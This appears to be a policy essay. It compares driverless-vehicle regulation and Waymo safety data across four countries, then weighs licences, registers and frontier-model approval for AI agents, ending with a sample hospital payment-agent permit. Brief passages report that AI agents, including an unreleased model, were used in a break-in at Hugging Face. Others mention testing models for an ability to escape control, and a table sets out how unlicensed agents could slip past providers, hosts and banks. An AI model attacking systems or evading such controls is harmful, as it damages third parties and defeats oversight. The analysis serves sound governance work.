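Germany, Japan and Great Britain have detailed powers over driverless services, but very few such services operate there. Most of the world's robotaxis are elsewhere. In September 2026, Kizilirmak put the number of robotaxis in commercial use at more than 8,000, in over 20 cities in countries such as the United States and China.

### How many driverless vehicles are there?

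Test permits, full permits and working services are easy to confuse, and a country that counts them together appears to have made more progress than it has.

| Country | Permits | Public services with nobody at the wheel | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | About 250 approved test vehicles and no Level 4 vehicle permit (April 2026) | No regular service (September 2026) | Up to 5 Moia vans in Hamburg, each with a safety monitor |
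| Japan | Fewer than a dozen permissions for specified automated operation (mid-2025) | Short fixed routes, some with staff aboard | Usually one or a few on each route |
| Great Britain | Passenger-service permits available since May 2026, but none for Waymo by mid-September | No Waymo service by mid-September | Test cars with people at the wheel |
| United States | Varies by state | Waymo in 15 cities, and smaller services (September 2026) | At least 3,800 Waymo cars |

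Germany passed its driverless vehicle law in 2021. Five years later, Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia began carrying members of the public in Hamburg, with a trained monitor in every van. Popa (2026) reports in *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* that the vans run between set stops in an area of about four square miles, and that the fleet should grow to ten. Several thousand people joined the waiting list, but the rides are free, so the list is weak evidence of demand for paid rides.

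The German government wants to move faster from pilots to regular service, partly through "model regions" planned with the states. In February 2026 opposition members of parliament asked 17 questions about these regions, including when they would start and how many vehicles they would have. The government's reply, *Modellregionen autonomes und vernetztes Fahren* (Bundesregierung, 2026), gives a single answer to all of them and leaves the details to a working group.

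Japan aimed to have driverless services in about 50 places by March 2026 and more than 100 by March 2028. Nine months before the first deadline, it had fewer than a dozen at Level 4. The transport ministry had subsidised about a hundred local projects in a single year, but most still had a driver. Even vehicles with a Level 4 permission may carry staff. A bus in Matsuyama, which runs for some 800 metres between a railway station and a ferry port, started its Level 4 service with a member of staff aboard.

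Britain's best-known pilot was a bus service across the Forth Road Bridge near Edinburgh, which ran from May 2023 to February 2025. Each bus had a driver at the wheel and a second employee to look after passengers. The operator closed the service because too few people used it. In 2025 the government brought forward its passenger-service permits from 2027 to spring 2026, and Waymo and the London company Wayve planned services in the city.

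The American fleet is much larger. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the number of cities served at 14 at the beginning of September, and Las Vegas followed later that month. The fleet table in *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) lists more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix.

Rides are easiest to count in California, where companies report them to the Public Utilities Commission. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides there in September 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state that quarter, but 47.9% of those miles had no passenger. Total mileage therefore makes the service look almost twice as useful as it is, and the empty cars still take up room on the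 road.

The same filings show that Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times in the quarter, or about once every 200 miles. Waymo had to report this as a condition of its permit. Seven companies had refused to give such figures to Senator Markey's office when he requested them by letter.

### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Nearly all the evidence concerns Waymo, because other robotaxi companies publish little or nothing about their mileage.

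In 2025 the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a study in which Waymo's researchers compared human drivers' crashes with Waymo's over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They took Waymo's crashes from its reports to NHTSA and the human crashes from police records, limited to passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo used. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections for Waymo.

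The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo instead measured the claims that other people make against a vehicle's liability insurance, which comes closer to counting the crashes that were the car's fault. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injury. Based on Swiss Re's data, human drivers would be expected to have about 78 and 26 over the same distance. Waymo gives the reductions as 88% and 92%. They were nearly as large, at 86% and 90%, when the comparison included only human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the difference is not only due to Waymo's cars being newer.

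Waymo's newest update runs to June 2026, covers 271.3 million miles and adds Atlanta. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average drivers would have had in the same places, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death (three crashes instead of about 58). Because many human crashes are never reported to the police, Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes by nearly half. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

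The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have told the police about. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same urban areas.

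The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin rate is based on just two crashes. The San Francisco figure may understate the difference because Waymo's cars kept mostly to the city, while the human drivers in the comparison were spread over the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's own benchmark gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, which is one reason its figures for San Francisco are better.

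The IIHS study is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies wrote the crash reports, often with passages blacked out. Almost half of the 64 cars were empty, so there were fewer people in them to hurt. That is a real benefit of sending an empty car to collect somebody, but it isn't evidence of how well the car drives. The institute's president, David Harkey, concluded in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". That seems to me an accurate summary of Waymo's record on ordinary city streets.

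All these comparisons are with actual human drivers, so they are good evidence that Waymo's cars do better than today's drivers, but they do not establish that the cars meet Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver. Waymo's updates and the IIHS study also exclude freeways, which California barred Waymo from using in November.

Deaths remain too rare for a reliable comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would die in 271 million miles of ordinary driving, and the difference between three deaths and one could easily be luck. Waymo accepts that it lacks the mileage to assess deaths separately. Its cars have been in fatal crashes, though they were not necessarily at fault. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone.

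### Recalls and federal investigations

Crash rates also miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars might slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it while the bus's red lights were flashing. Waymo said it had already installed the remedy, a software update, in every affected car in November. But most of the known incidents happened after that, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), and on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked.

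*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March. The first change evidently did not solve the problem, though a later one may have. The June recall over freeway roadworks was likewise followed by new incursions in November.

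Other faults emerged in similar ways. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars that might run into gates and chains, a year after NHTSA began investigating such collisions. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles the same month, after one of its robotaxis collided with a car in Las Vegas.

In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that its car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6. An average driver might well have done worse, but the crash statistics cannot show whether a careful driver would have been going 17 miles an hour past a school at drop-off time.

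### Did strict approval slow deployment?

Kizilirmak finds it understandable that Germany has mostly trials, given its step-by-step approvals. The timing fits this explanation, as does Bitkom's complaint about double checks. There is also some direct evidence from Japan, where the government set out in 2024 to cut the usual time for approving a Level 4 service from about eleven months to two, presumably because officials thought the procedure was too slow.

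But in the United States, more than half of Waymo's cars are in California, which has the most demanding approvals of any state where the company operates. Georgia, with much lighter rules, has just over 200. Waymo opened to the public in permissive Arizona in 2020, two years before San Francisco, so California's rules may have delayed the service there. California still became the largest market, perhaps because it has large, rich cities with mild weather and Waymo's headquarters.

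There are at least four other explanations for Germany's slow start:

- **Technology.** Volkswagen had planned to use software from the American company Argo AI in its driverless vans. Argo closed in October 2022, and Volkswagen had to continue with another supplier, Mobileye. No German official caused that delay.
- **Investment.** Even General Motors stopped funding Cruise, while Waymo raised $16 billion in a single round in February 2026. Few European companies could find such sums for a business that might not make money for years.
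- **Market size.** A robotaxi company can reach several big American cities under one language and a similar set of road rules. Many German cities also have good public transport, which leaves less demand for taxis.
- **Late European rules.** The EU's approval for fully automated vehicles dates only from 2022, and its limit on numbers gives a manufacturer little reason to design one for Europe.

The KBA's files could help distinguish between these explanations. If manufacturers applied for Level 4 permits years ago and are still waiting, the approval process is a likely cause. If few applied, the vehicles were probably not ready, although a company may put off applying because it expects a long wait. The dates of applications, decisions and requests for more evidence would therefore be more informative than the number of permits.

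Moia may soon provide a better test. Popa reports that it planned to launch the same van in Los Angeles with Uber and in Orlando with the shuttle company Beep before the end of 2026. If the van runs without a safety monitor in Florida long before it does in Hamburg, German approval will look like the obstacle to removing the monitor, rather than the technology. If monitors stay in all three cities, the technology will look like the obstacle. The comparison would be imperfect because Orlando's wide roads are easier to drive than Hamburg's.

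### What has the delay cost?

Some argue that every year of caution means more people killed by human drivers. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association complains, in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept human drivers' safety record. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled the choice between deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers and waiting years for much safer ones, and found that deploying early prevented more harm.

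People who hold this view also note that the House of Representatives passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act without opposition in 2017, but the Senate never passed its version. The Act would eventually have let each manufacturer deploy 100,000 exempted vehicles a year, compared with 2,500 under existing law. General Motors asked in 2022 for permission to use the Origin, a robotaxi without a steering wheel, and shelved the vehicle two years later, citing regulatory uncertainty.

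Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of what Germany has lost so far. They imply that its cars avoid one serious-injury crash for every five million miles driven. A German fleet that drove as much as Waymo now does in California, about 133 million miles a year, would avoid some 27 such crashes a year at American rates. The true number would probably be lower, because Germany has about half as many road deaths per kilometre as the United States. Germany has around 50,000 serious road injuries a year, so the loss to date is small in proportion. Delay would do far more harm if it held back a fleet a hundred times larger.

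The failed federal bill is weaker evidence than its supporters suggest. Waymo built its fleet without it by keeping steering wheels in its vehicles. The bill's failure also created no approval procedure, and it left the country without the bill's exemptions and the safety assessments it would have required of manufacturers.

The opposite view is that permits catch problems and keep the public's trust. Teoh and colleagues observe that two notorious crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down Uber's and Cruise's driverless programmes. If one bad crash can end a company's programme, careful approval may bring more robotaxis in the long run. The main weakness of the RAND argument is that it holds only if early crashes do not turn people against the cars.

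California's permits let officials act against Cruise and Waymo within days or weeks of learning what had happened, but officials caught these problems after the cars had entered service. Approval in advance may have prevented other problems, but nobody can count crashes that did not happen. There is equally little evidence on whether regulation has increased public trust. Ridership in California has grown strongly since Cruise's suspension, which could be because firm regulation reassured people or because Waymo offered a good service. In a survey by the American Automobile Association in early 2025, only 13% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it.

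Governments also compete to attract the driverless vehicle industry. Germany's coalition wants the country to become a lead market for autonomous driving, and Britain brought its permits forward partly to attract companies and investment. This competition could tempt a government to approve a service before its officials are ready to supervise it, but so far governments have not generally raced to loosen their rules. Texas began requiring authorisation as driverless cars multiplied on its roads, and California gave its DMV new powers in the same year Waymo's rides there reached a record.

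### What can this record support for agents?

No country assigned some robotaxis to strict approval and others to none, so the record cannot establish that permits make driverless vehicles safer. Waymo's results were not consistently better under stricter rules. Compared with local drivers, its cars had 87% fewer injury crashes in Atlanta, under Georgia's light rules, and 90% fewer in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, under California's strict ones. These results seem to reflect one company's care more than the effect of any regime. A less careful company might have shown much more clearly whether approval makes a difference.

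California's experience supports the more modest claim that a demanding permit can coexist with a large and growing service. Robotaxis are therefore poor evidence that any licence for AI agents would end their use. But a law can also be in force for years before anyone runs much of a service under it, as in Germany and Japan.

The safety evidence also accumulated slowly. Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024, and its fleet could grow only as fast as it could obtain and equip cars. Regulators and researchers therefore had several years in which a serious fault would have affected relatively few people. But a developer can release a new AI agent to a million customers in a week, so an authority that planned to learn from early use, as American regulators did with robotaxis, would have to slow that expansion deliberately.

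The argument about the harm of delay doesn't transfer easily to AI agents either. A robotaxi's main benefit and main danger are both measured in injuries, so a researcher can subtract one from the other. The Manchester agent saves an employee an afternoon but may lose a family its hotel room, so the gain and loss differ in kind and fall on different people. Even a rough comparison would also need the rate at which humans cause harm doing the same work, which police records provide for driving but which isn't available for office work.

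## Should general-purpose AI agents need a licence, and what could one look like?

Waymo needed approval from two Californian agencies to carry paying passengers in San Francisco without a driver, but the Manchester firm needs no approval to connect an agent to its email and payment card. A licensing requirement would change that only if an authority had something useful to check and could stop unlicensed agents.

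### What permission does an agent need today?

A firm in the European Union would be almost as free. The European Commission considers the AI Act's existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents", according to *AI Agents Fall Under Existing AI System and GPAI Rules*, so a developer's duties depend largely on what its agent is for. The strictest rules apply to high-risk uses, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. For most of these uses, the developer will assess its own system before selling it, which is a form of self-certification.

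Even that duty does not start until 2 December 2027, the new date given in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The delay allows time to finish the technical standards (Mayer Brown, 2026). Developers of the largest general-purpose models must already notify the Commission, but they do not have to wait for its approval.

The United States has no federal statute on agents. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent board oversight, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. President Trump called it "morally binding", so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but not a fine. The accord mentions possible later laws, but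 VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found none by December. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these requires a developer to wait for official approval.

Britain has left AI mainly to existing regulators since a 2023 white paper. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate and give guidance, but it has no penalties and no approval procedure.

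Singapore has written a framework specifically for agents, under which organisations should assess and limit risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, install technical controls and help users to act responsibly, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). A permit could sensibly cover the same four areas, but the official announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the framework as guidance. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

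China comes closest to requiring approval before release. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield notes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that China registers algorithms and chatbots, and that under a 2024 draft standard for licensing models, a model must answer a set share of official test questions "correctly". This is a real hurdle for companies offering chatbots to the public, but it tests only what a model writes. An agent could pay a false invoice even if its model had answered every question acceptably.

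An agent may also need permission because of the work it does. A British company needs financial authorisation to use an agent to manage other people's investments, and software that diagnoses patients may count as a medical device. Outside such fields, none of the four countries with driverless-vehicle regimes requires approval for a general-purpose agent before its release.

### The argument for a licence

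The case for licensing general-purpose AI agents rests on four premises: agents affect people who never agreed to deal with them, the harm may be severe or irreversible, the prospect of paying compensation does too little to prevent it, and an authority can tell in advance which agents are safe enough.

AI agents affect strangers, but so do office clerks, who can also cancel the wrong booking or pay a swindler, and no state licenses clerks. The difference is that a hotel dealing with a clerk can usually find the employer. Hadfield asks who is party to a contract that an agent makes after working for days without supervision. Even if that is the user who gave it the task, the hotel may be unable to find out who the user is. This is a good argument for a public register linking each agent to a responsible person, but not for a licence, because the register would solve the hotel's problem even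 if no official had ever examined the agent.

Agents vary far more than cars in how much harm they can do. Any car can kill somebody, but an agent that compares menus can do very little harm. Most agents are therefore not dangerous enough to justify a licence. Some are, because the possible harm depends on what the deployer lets the agent access as well as on how capable its model is. A weak model that orders a hospital's medicines could hurt more people than a capable one that reads menus. Some of this harm is also permanent, since leaked patient records cannot be made private again. So a licensing law would have to be based on an agent's access as well as its model's capability.

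Defenders of liability reply that having to compensate victims already gives companies a reason to be careful. They add that liability relies on the developer's knowledge of its own product, so officials do not have to foresee what might go wrong. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works well where companies understand the risks better than the state does, but badly where a company could not pay for all the harm or victims are unlikely to sue.

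Suppose a developer has assets of £10 million and its agent has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing £1 billion of damage. The expected damage is £1 million a year. But the developer can never pay more than £10 million, so its expected cost is £10,000 a year. A precaution that removed the danger for £500,000 a year would be worthwhile for society, but the company would be spending that money to avoid an expected loss of only £10,000.

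Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, but an insurer setting a premium would face the same difficulty as a licensing official. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep existing liability and add regulation, according to a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone is not enough. They are right about harm that exceeds what a company owns or that victims cannot trace.

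The weakest premise of licensing is that an authority can judge safety in advance. Drug regulators have an established science of trials, but Hadfield describes the methods for probing AI models as largely ad hoc and says that private companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. Perlo and colleagues similarly argue that robots' autonomy and continuous learning strain the usual methods of safety testing, though they still recommend mandatory certification.

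An official can assess the purchasing agent by checking the limits placed on it instead of predicting what its model will do, but this doesn't work for an agent that may take on any task.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepts that decisions to block AI models will involve contested judgement calls, given the state of the science. He thinks a government should make them because companies will not weigh the public's interest accurately. His argument is persuasive where a mistake could be catastrophic, since refusing permission under uncertainty may then be sensible. It is a poor basis for licensing ordinary office agents, most of which could do little harm.

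The argument therefore supports licensing agents that have a defined job and access to something important. The last premise would not hold for a general-purpose agent licensed to do whatever its users ask, because the authority would be vouching for work that nobody had described to it.

### Who could stop an unlicensed agent?

A state can enforce driverless-vehicle permits because it controls the roads. Cars must carry number plates and drive in public, where police can stop them. AI agents have no equivalent public space, but they depend on services that other people run.

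| Point of control | What it could do | If the model's weights are public | If the agent runs abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Refuse requests from an unlicensed deployer | The deployer can run its own copy and avoid the provider | Foreign providers may comply to keep domestic customers |
| Cloud hosts | Shut down the agent's servers | Control remains over rented servers, but not over a deployer's own computers | The deployer can choose a host in another country |
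| Payment networks | Refuse the agent's payments | Control remains | Banks already apply many rules across borders, but cryptocurrency can avoid them |
| Identity systems | Withhold a credential that websites and banks require | Control remains wherever somebody checks | Countries must recognise each other's credentials |
| Regulated professions | Discipline the hospital, bank or lawyer using the agent | Control remains | The regulator reaches only those it has licensed |

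Model providers could act fastest against an agent, by rejecting its next request. But a provider may not know whether a request to "approve item 14" concerns a lunch order or a surgeon's salary. A provider also loses control when a deployer downloads its model and runs it privately. Hadfield considered such open-weight models too small to count as frontier models when she wrote, but the best now trail the leading closed models by only some months. A regime that relied on providers would therefore leave out capable agents.

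Cloud hosts could catch some unlicensed agents, because a company running thousands of agents usually rents computers. The American government proposed in 2024 that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Such checks would help identify who was behind an agent, but they would not show the host what the agent was doing, and they would miss small models running on personal laptops.

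Hadfield proposes spreading the work of enforcement by requiring companies that buy access to a model to verify its registration, as employers check whether an applicant may work in the country. Anyone who deals with an agent could have a similar duty. A foreign developer would then need to register to find customers, and the authority could cut off a dangerous agent by revoking its registration.

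How often counterparties checked an agent's registration would matter a great deal. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 17,280 actions a day. If its counterparties checked only once each morning, it could take nearly that many actions after losing its registration. Hadfield suggests that software might verify a model each time someone calls on it, and a bank could likewise verify an agent with each payment.

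Banks are the most promising place to start for agents that handle money. They already identify their customers and block suspicious payments, whichever model sent the instruction and wherever it ran. They cannot help with an agent that deletes files or breaks into a website, because these actions need not involve a payment. OpenAI's agents, for example, did not need to buy anything from Hugging Face to attack it.

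A system of digital identities could cover more kinds of action, but only if agents were identified as agents. An employee can give an agent her own password, and a hotel's website would then treat it as an ordinary customer. Criminals would steal valid credentials, as car thieves steal number plates. Checking identities would also burden small businesses, so the duty should apply first to banks, hospitals and the operators of large platforms, which have the staff to do it and the most to lose.

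Professional regulation avoids much of this trouble. Like a car on a public street, a hospital is easy for a regulator to find. It has an address, a licence and managers whom the regulator can summon. If it deploys an agent without permission, the regulator does not have to locate the agent or find out who trained it.

No licensing scheme would stop a criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer and uses it to attack foreign websites, just as licensing drivers does not stop car theft. Protection against such a person has to come from secure software and the police, and lawmakers should not claim that licensing would provide it.

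### Registration, private certification and sector permits

Registration is the least burdensome alternative to a licence. Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed in 2023 that developers register models larger than GPT-4, then the largest. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how they trained and tested a model and what risks they knew about, but they would not have to pass a test. Officials would learn what companies were building before deciding what to forbid, a modest aim that suits the present state of knowledge.

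Hadfield's register for agents would instead be a public record of who is responsible for each agent and where to send legal papers, much like the details that companies file. She thinks the law might in time let agents own property and be sued themselves. She recognises that they would then need assets or insurance. This condition is essential, because without it a firm could put its riskiest work in the name of an agent that couldn't pay damages.

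A register also needs a rule about what counts as one agent. A car keeps its registration number for years, but a deployer may start a thousand copies of an agent and delete them within an hour. Registering the deployment, with its owner and purpose, and issuing each copy a short-lived credential linked to that entry would be more practical. A hotel dealing with one of the copies could then identify the firm that deployed it without a record of every copy.

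Registering an agent doesn't show whether it is any good. To address this, Hadfield proposes a "regulatory market", an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set the outcome it wanted and license private companies to write detailed requirements for achieving it. Developers would choose one of these companies and comply with its rules. These companies could hire engineers more easily than a ministry can, and competition would give them a reason to find better tests.

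It would also give private regulators a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities and could switch agencies if they disliked the result. As a safeguard, Hadfield would require private regulators to keep showing the government that their methods achieved the required outcome. This could work for driverless cars, for which she suggests an accident rate below that of human drivers. Without such a measure for office work, a government would have trouble noticing that a private regulator had become too lenient.

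If AI agents needed a separate permit for each trade, regulators would not have to agree on one measure of success. A health regulator could assess an agent's effects on patients, and a financial regulator its effects on savers. The drawback is repeated work, because ten regulators might each examine the same model and reach different conclusions. A shared technical examination would prevent this, just as one by Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) could save the German states from each examining the same vehicle.

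### Approval of frontier models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests a federal law that would cover the most capable models rather than particular jobs. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a means of pacing the frontier. According to the passages that Lifland quotes, a company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they had licensed, would then examine the model. A much more capable model could not help improve its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days.

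The government could also block a model that presented an unacceptable risk. This veto is weaker than California's control over robotaxis, which must stay off the road until the DMV grants them a permit. Under a veto, a model could presumably be released if officials were busy or undecided. Legislators could prevent this by requiring a decision before release, but they would then need to set a deadline and provide enough staff to meet it.

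The outline has the strength of covering internal use, since neither a release permit nor a deployment licence would have applied to the unreleased model behind most of the break-in at Hugging Face. It would also allow other rules alongside it. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, with the states free to go further in most areas, whereas the draft SELF DRIVE Act takes the opposite approach for cars.

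David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company would use the law to keep out rivals. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs the rules impose. He says the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

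The danger is real, and it depends largely on where the law sets its threshold. In October Sacks criticised a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, for treating any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations as frontier. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports his warning that this would eventually cover start-ups. Suppose that such a training run costs £20 million now and that the price of computing halves every two years. In six years the run would cost £2.5 million, and the law would cover companies that legislators did not have in mind when they passed it. A regulator could prevent this by reviewing the threshold every year. Hadfield and her co-authors expected the threshold in their own proposal to change.

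Defenders of the plan can say that a high threshold would exempt small models. But safety advocates also argue, as VandeHei and Allen note, that small models can be dangerous, especially those that anyone can download and alter. If small models are dangerous enough to regulate, the threshold must fall, and the costs will reach the firms Sacks is worried about. It would be better to reserve expensive tests for frontier models and regulate small models through the access that deployers give them. A start-up that built on a tested model could also save money by relying on the existing test results.

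Some supporters of regulation are also suspicious of Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours rules for AI but points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race, and asks whether the industry should police itself. An idea can be good even if the person proposing it stands to benefit, but public officials, not the companies, should set the threshold, choose the testers and publish reasons for their decisions.

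A hospital would still learn little from a frontier model's approval about whether an agent built on it will pay the right supplier, because the tests would cover dangers such as help with biological weapons or an ability to escape control. Governments should therefore test frontier models before release and before risky internal use, register agents that deal with outsiders on their own, and require permits for jobs in which a mistake could do serious harm. Ordinary liability is enough for low-risk work such as menus, and no government should issue a general licence to do office work.

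### A permit for a hospital's payment agent

Suppose a hospital in Leeds receives 4,000 invoices a month, worth £4 million in total, and wants an agent to pay them. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore agentic AI framework* mentions that agents can now make payments and that unauthorised actions are a risk. The hospital could start today. Even in the EU, paying suppliers would probably not count as a high-risk use. Under a permit regime, the hospital's application might look like this.

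| Field | Entry | Can anyone fill it in with confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The hospital, with a technical file from the agent's developer | Yes |
| Authority | The health regulator, after consulting a technical body | No. Nobody has this job |
| Domain | Pay invoices that match an order and a delivery record. Use only bank accounts that staff have verified. Pay up to £20,000 an invoice and £400,000 a day. No patient records, web browser or creation of other agents | Yes |
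| Evidence | Three months of payments that staff approve one by one, followed by attempted frauds by an outside tester | Partly. The trial measures ordinary errors better than resistance to fraud |
| Supervisor | A trained accounts officer, on duty whenever the agent can pay | Yes, if the trial shows how many queries to expect |
| Insurance | £2 million for misdirected payments | Partly. The amount is easier to set than the premium |
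| Reports | Serious incidents within five days, to the authority and anyone affected. Monthly totals of payments, errors and near misses | Yes |
| Changes | Approved tests and a supervised trial for each new model. Fresh approval for any wider access | Partly. A short trial can miss a small deterioration |
| Suspension | A payment outside the domain, a lapse in supervision, an unreported change, false information, or a fault found in the same model elsewhere | Yes for the grounds, less so for the effect on patients |

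The domain is the easiest part to defend, because the hospital's bank can enforce the accounts and the limits whatever the agent does. A swindler who emails new bank details would have to deceive the employee who verifies accounts rather than the agent, so the authority should examine that employee's procedure as closely as it examines the software.

Bank limits do not help if the agent fails to pay. Suppose it wrongly treats an invoice for dialysis supplies as a duplicate and sets it aside. After two months the supplier may stop delivering, and patients could suffer. The permit should therefore list critical suppliers and require a separate program that alerts staff when one of their invoices is three days overdue.

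The evidence would be better than for most office agents, since hospitals keep accounts and auditors look for duplicate and mistaken payments. The authority could compare the agent's errors with those of the staff who previously did the work. If the agent handled 12,000 invoices in three months without a mistake, the rule of three would put its error rate below one in 4,000. That still allows up to 12 mistakes among the 48,000 invoices in a year, which may well be fewer than the staff made. But the trial would reveal little about fraud, and an outside tester can try only the tricks she thinks of.

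The supervisor would probably have time to examine referred invoices properly. If the agent refers 3% of invoices to her, she will have 120 a month, or about six each working day, which would take an hour at ten minutes each. The hospital could include a few false invoices to check for what Singapore's framework calls automation bias, too much trust in a system that has performed well.

The insurance figure comes from the daily limit. If the hospital checks its accounts weekly, it could lose at most £2 million to five working days of wrong payments, and it should recover much of that because every payment goes to a known supplier. The premium is harder to set because many hospitals might use the same model. It is also unclear whether this policy or the hospital's existing cover would pay if a missed delivery harmed patients.

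A suspension could itself endanger patients, so the permit should require staff to pay the critical suppliers by hand for a few days each year.

The largest gap is the lack of a suitable authority to issue the licence. Britain's care regulator knows hospitals but has no experience of approving payment software, while the financial regulator knows payments but does not supervise a hospital paying its own bills. The country's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but cannot issue licences. One solution, based on Japan's procedure, would be for the health regulator to make the decision and for a technical body to be required to advise it on the agent. Parliament would have to give both bodies these roles, and the technical body would need enough engineers to deliver its advice before the developer replaced the model.
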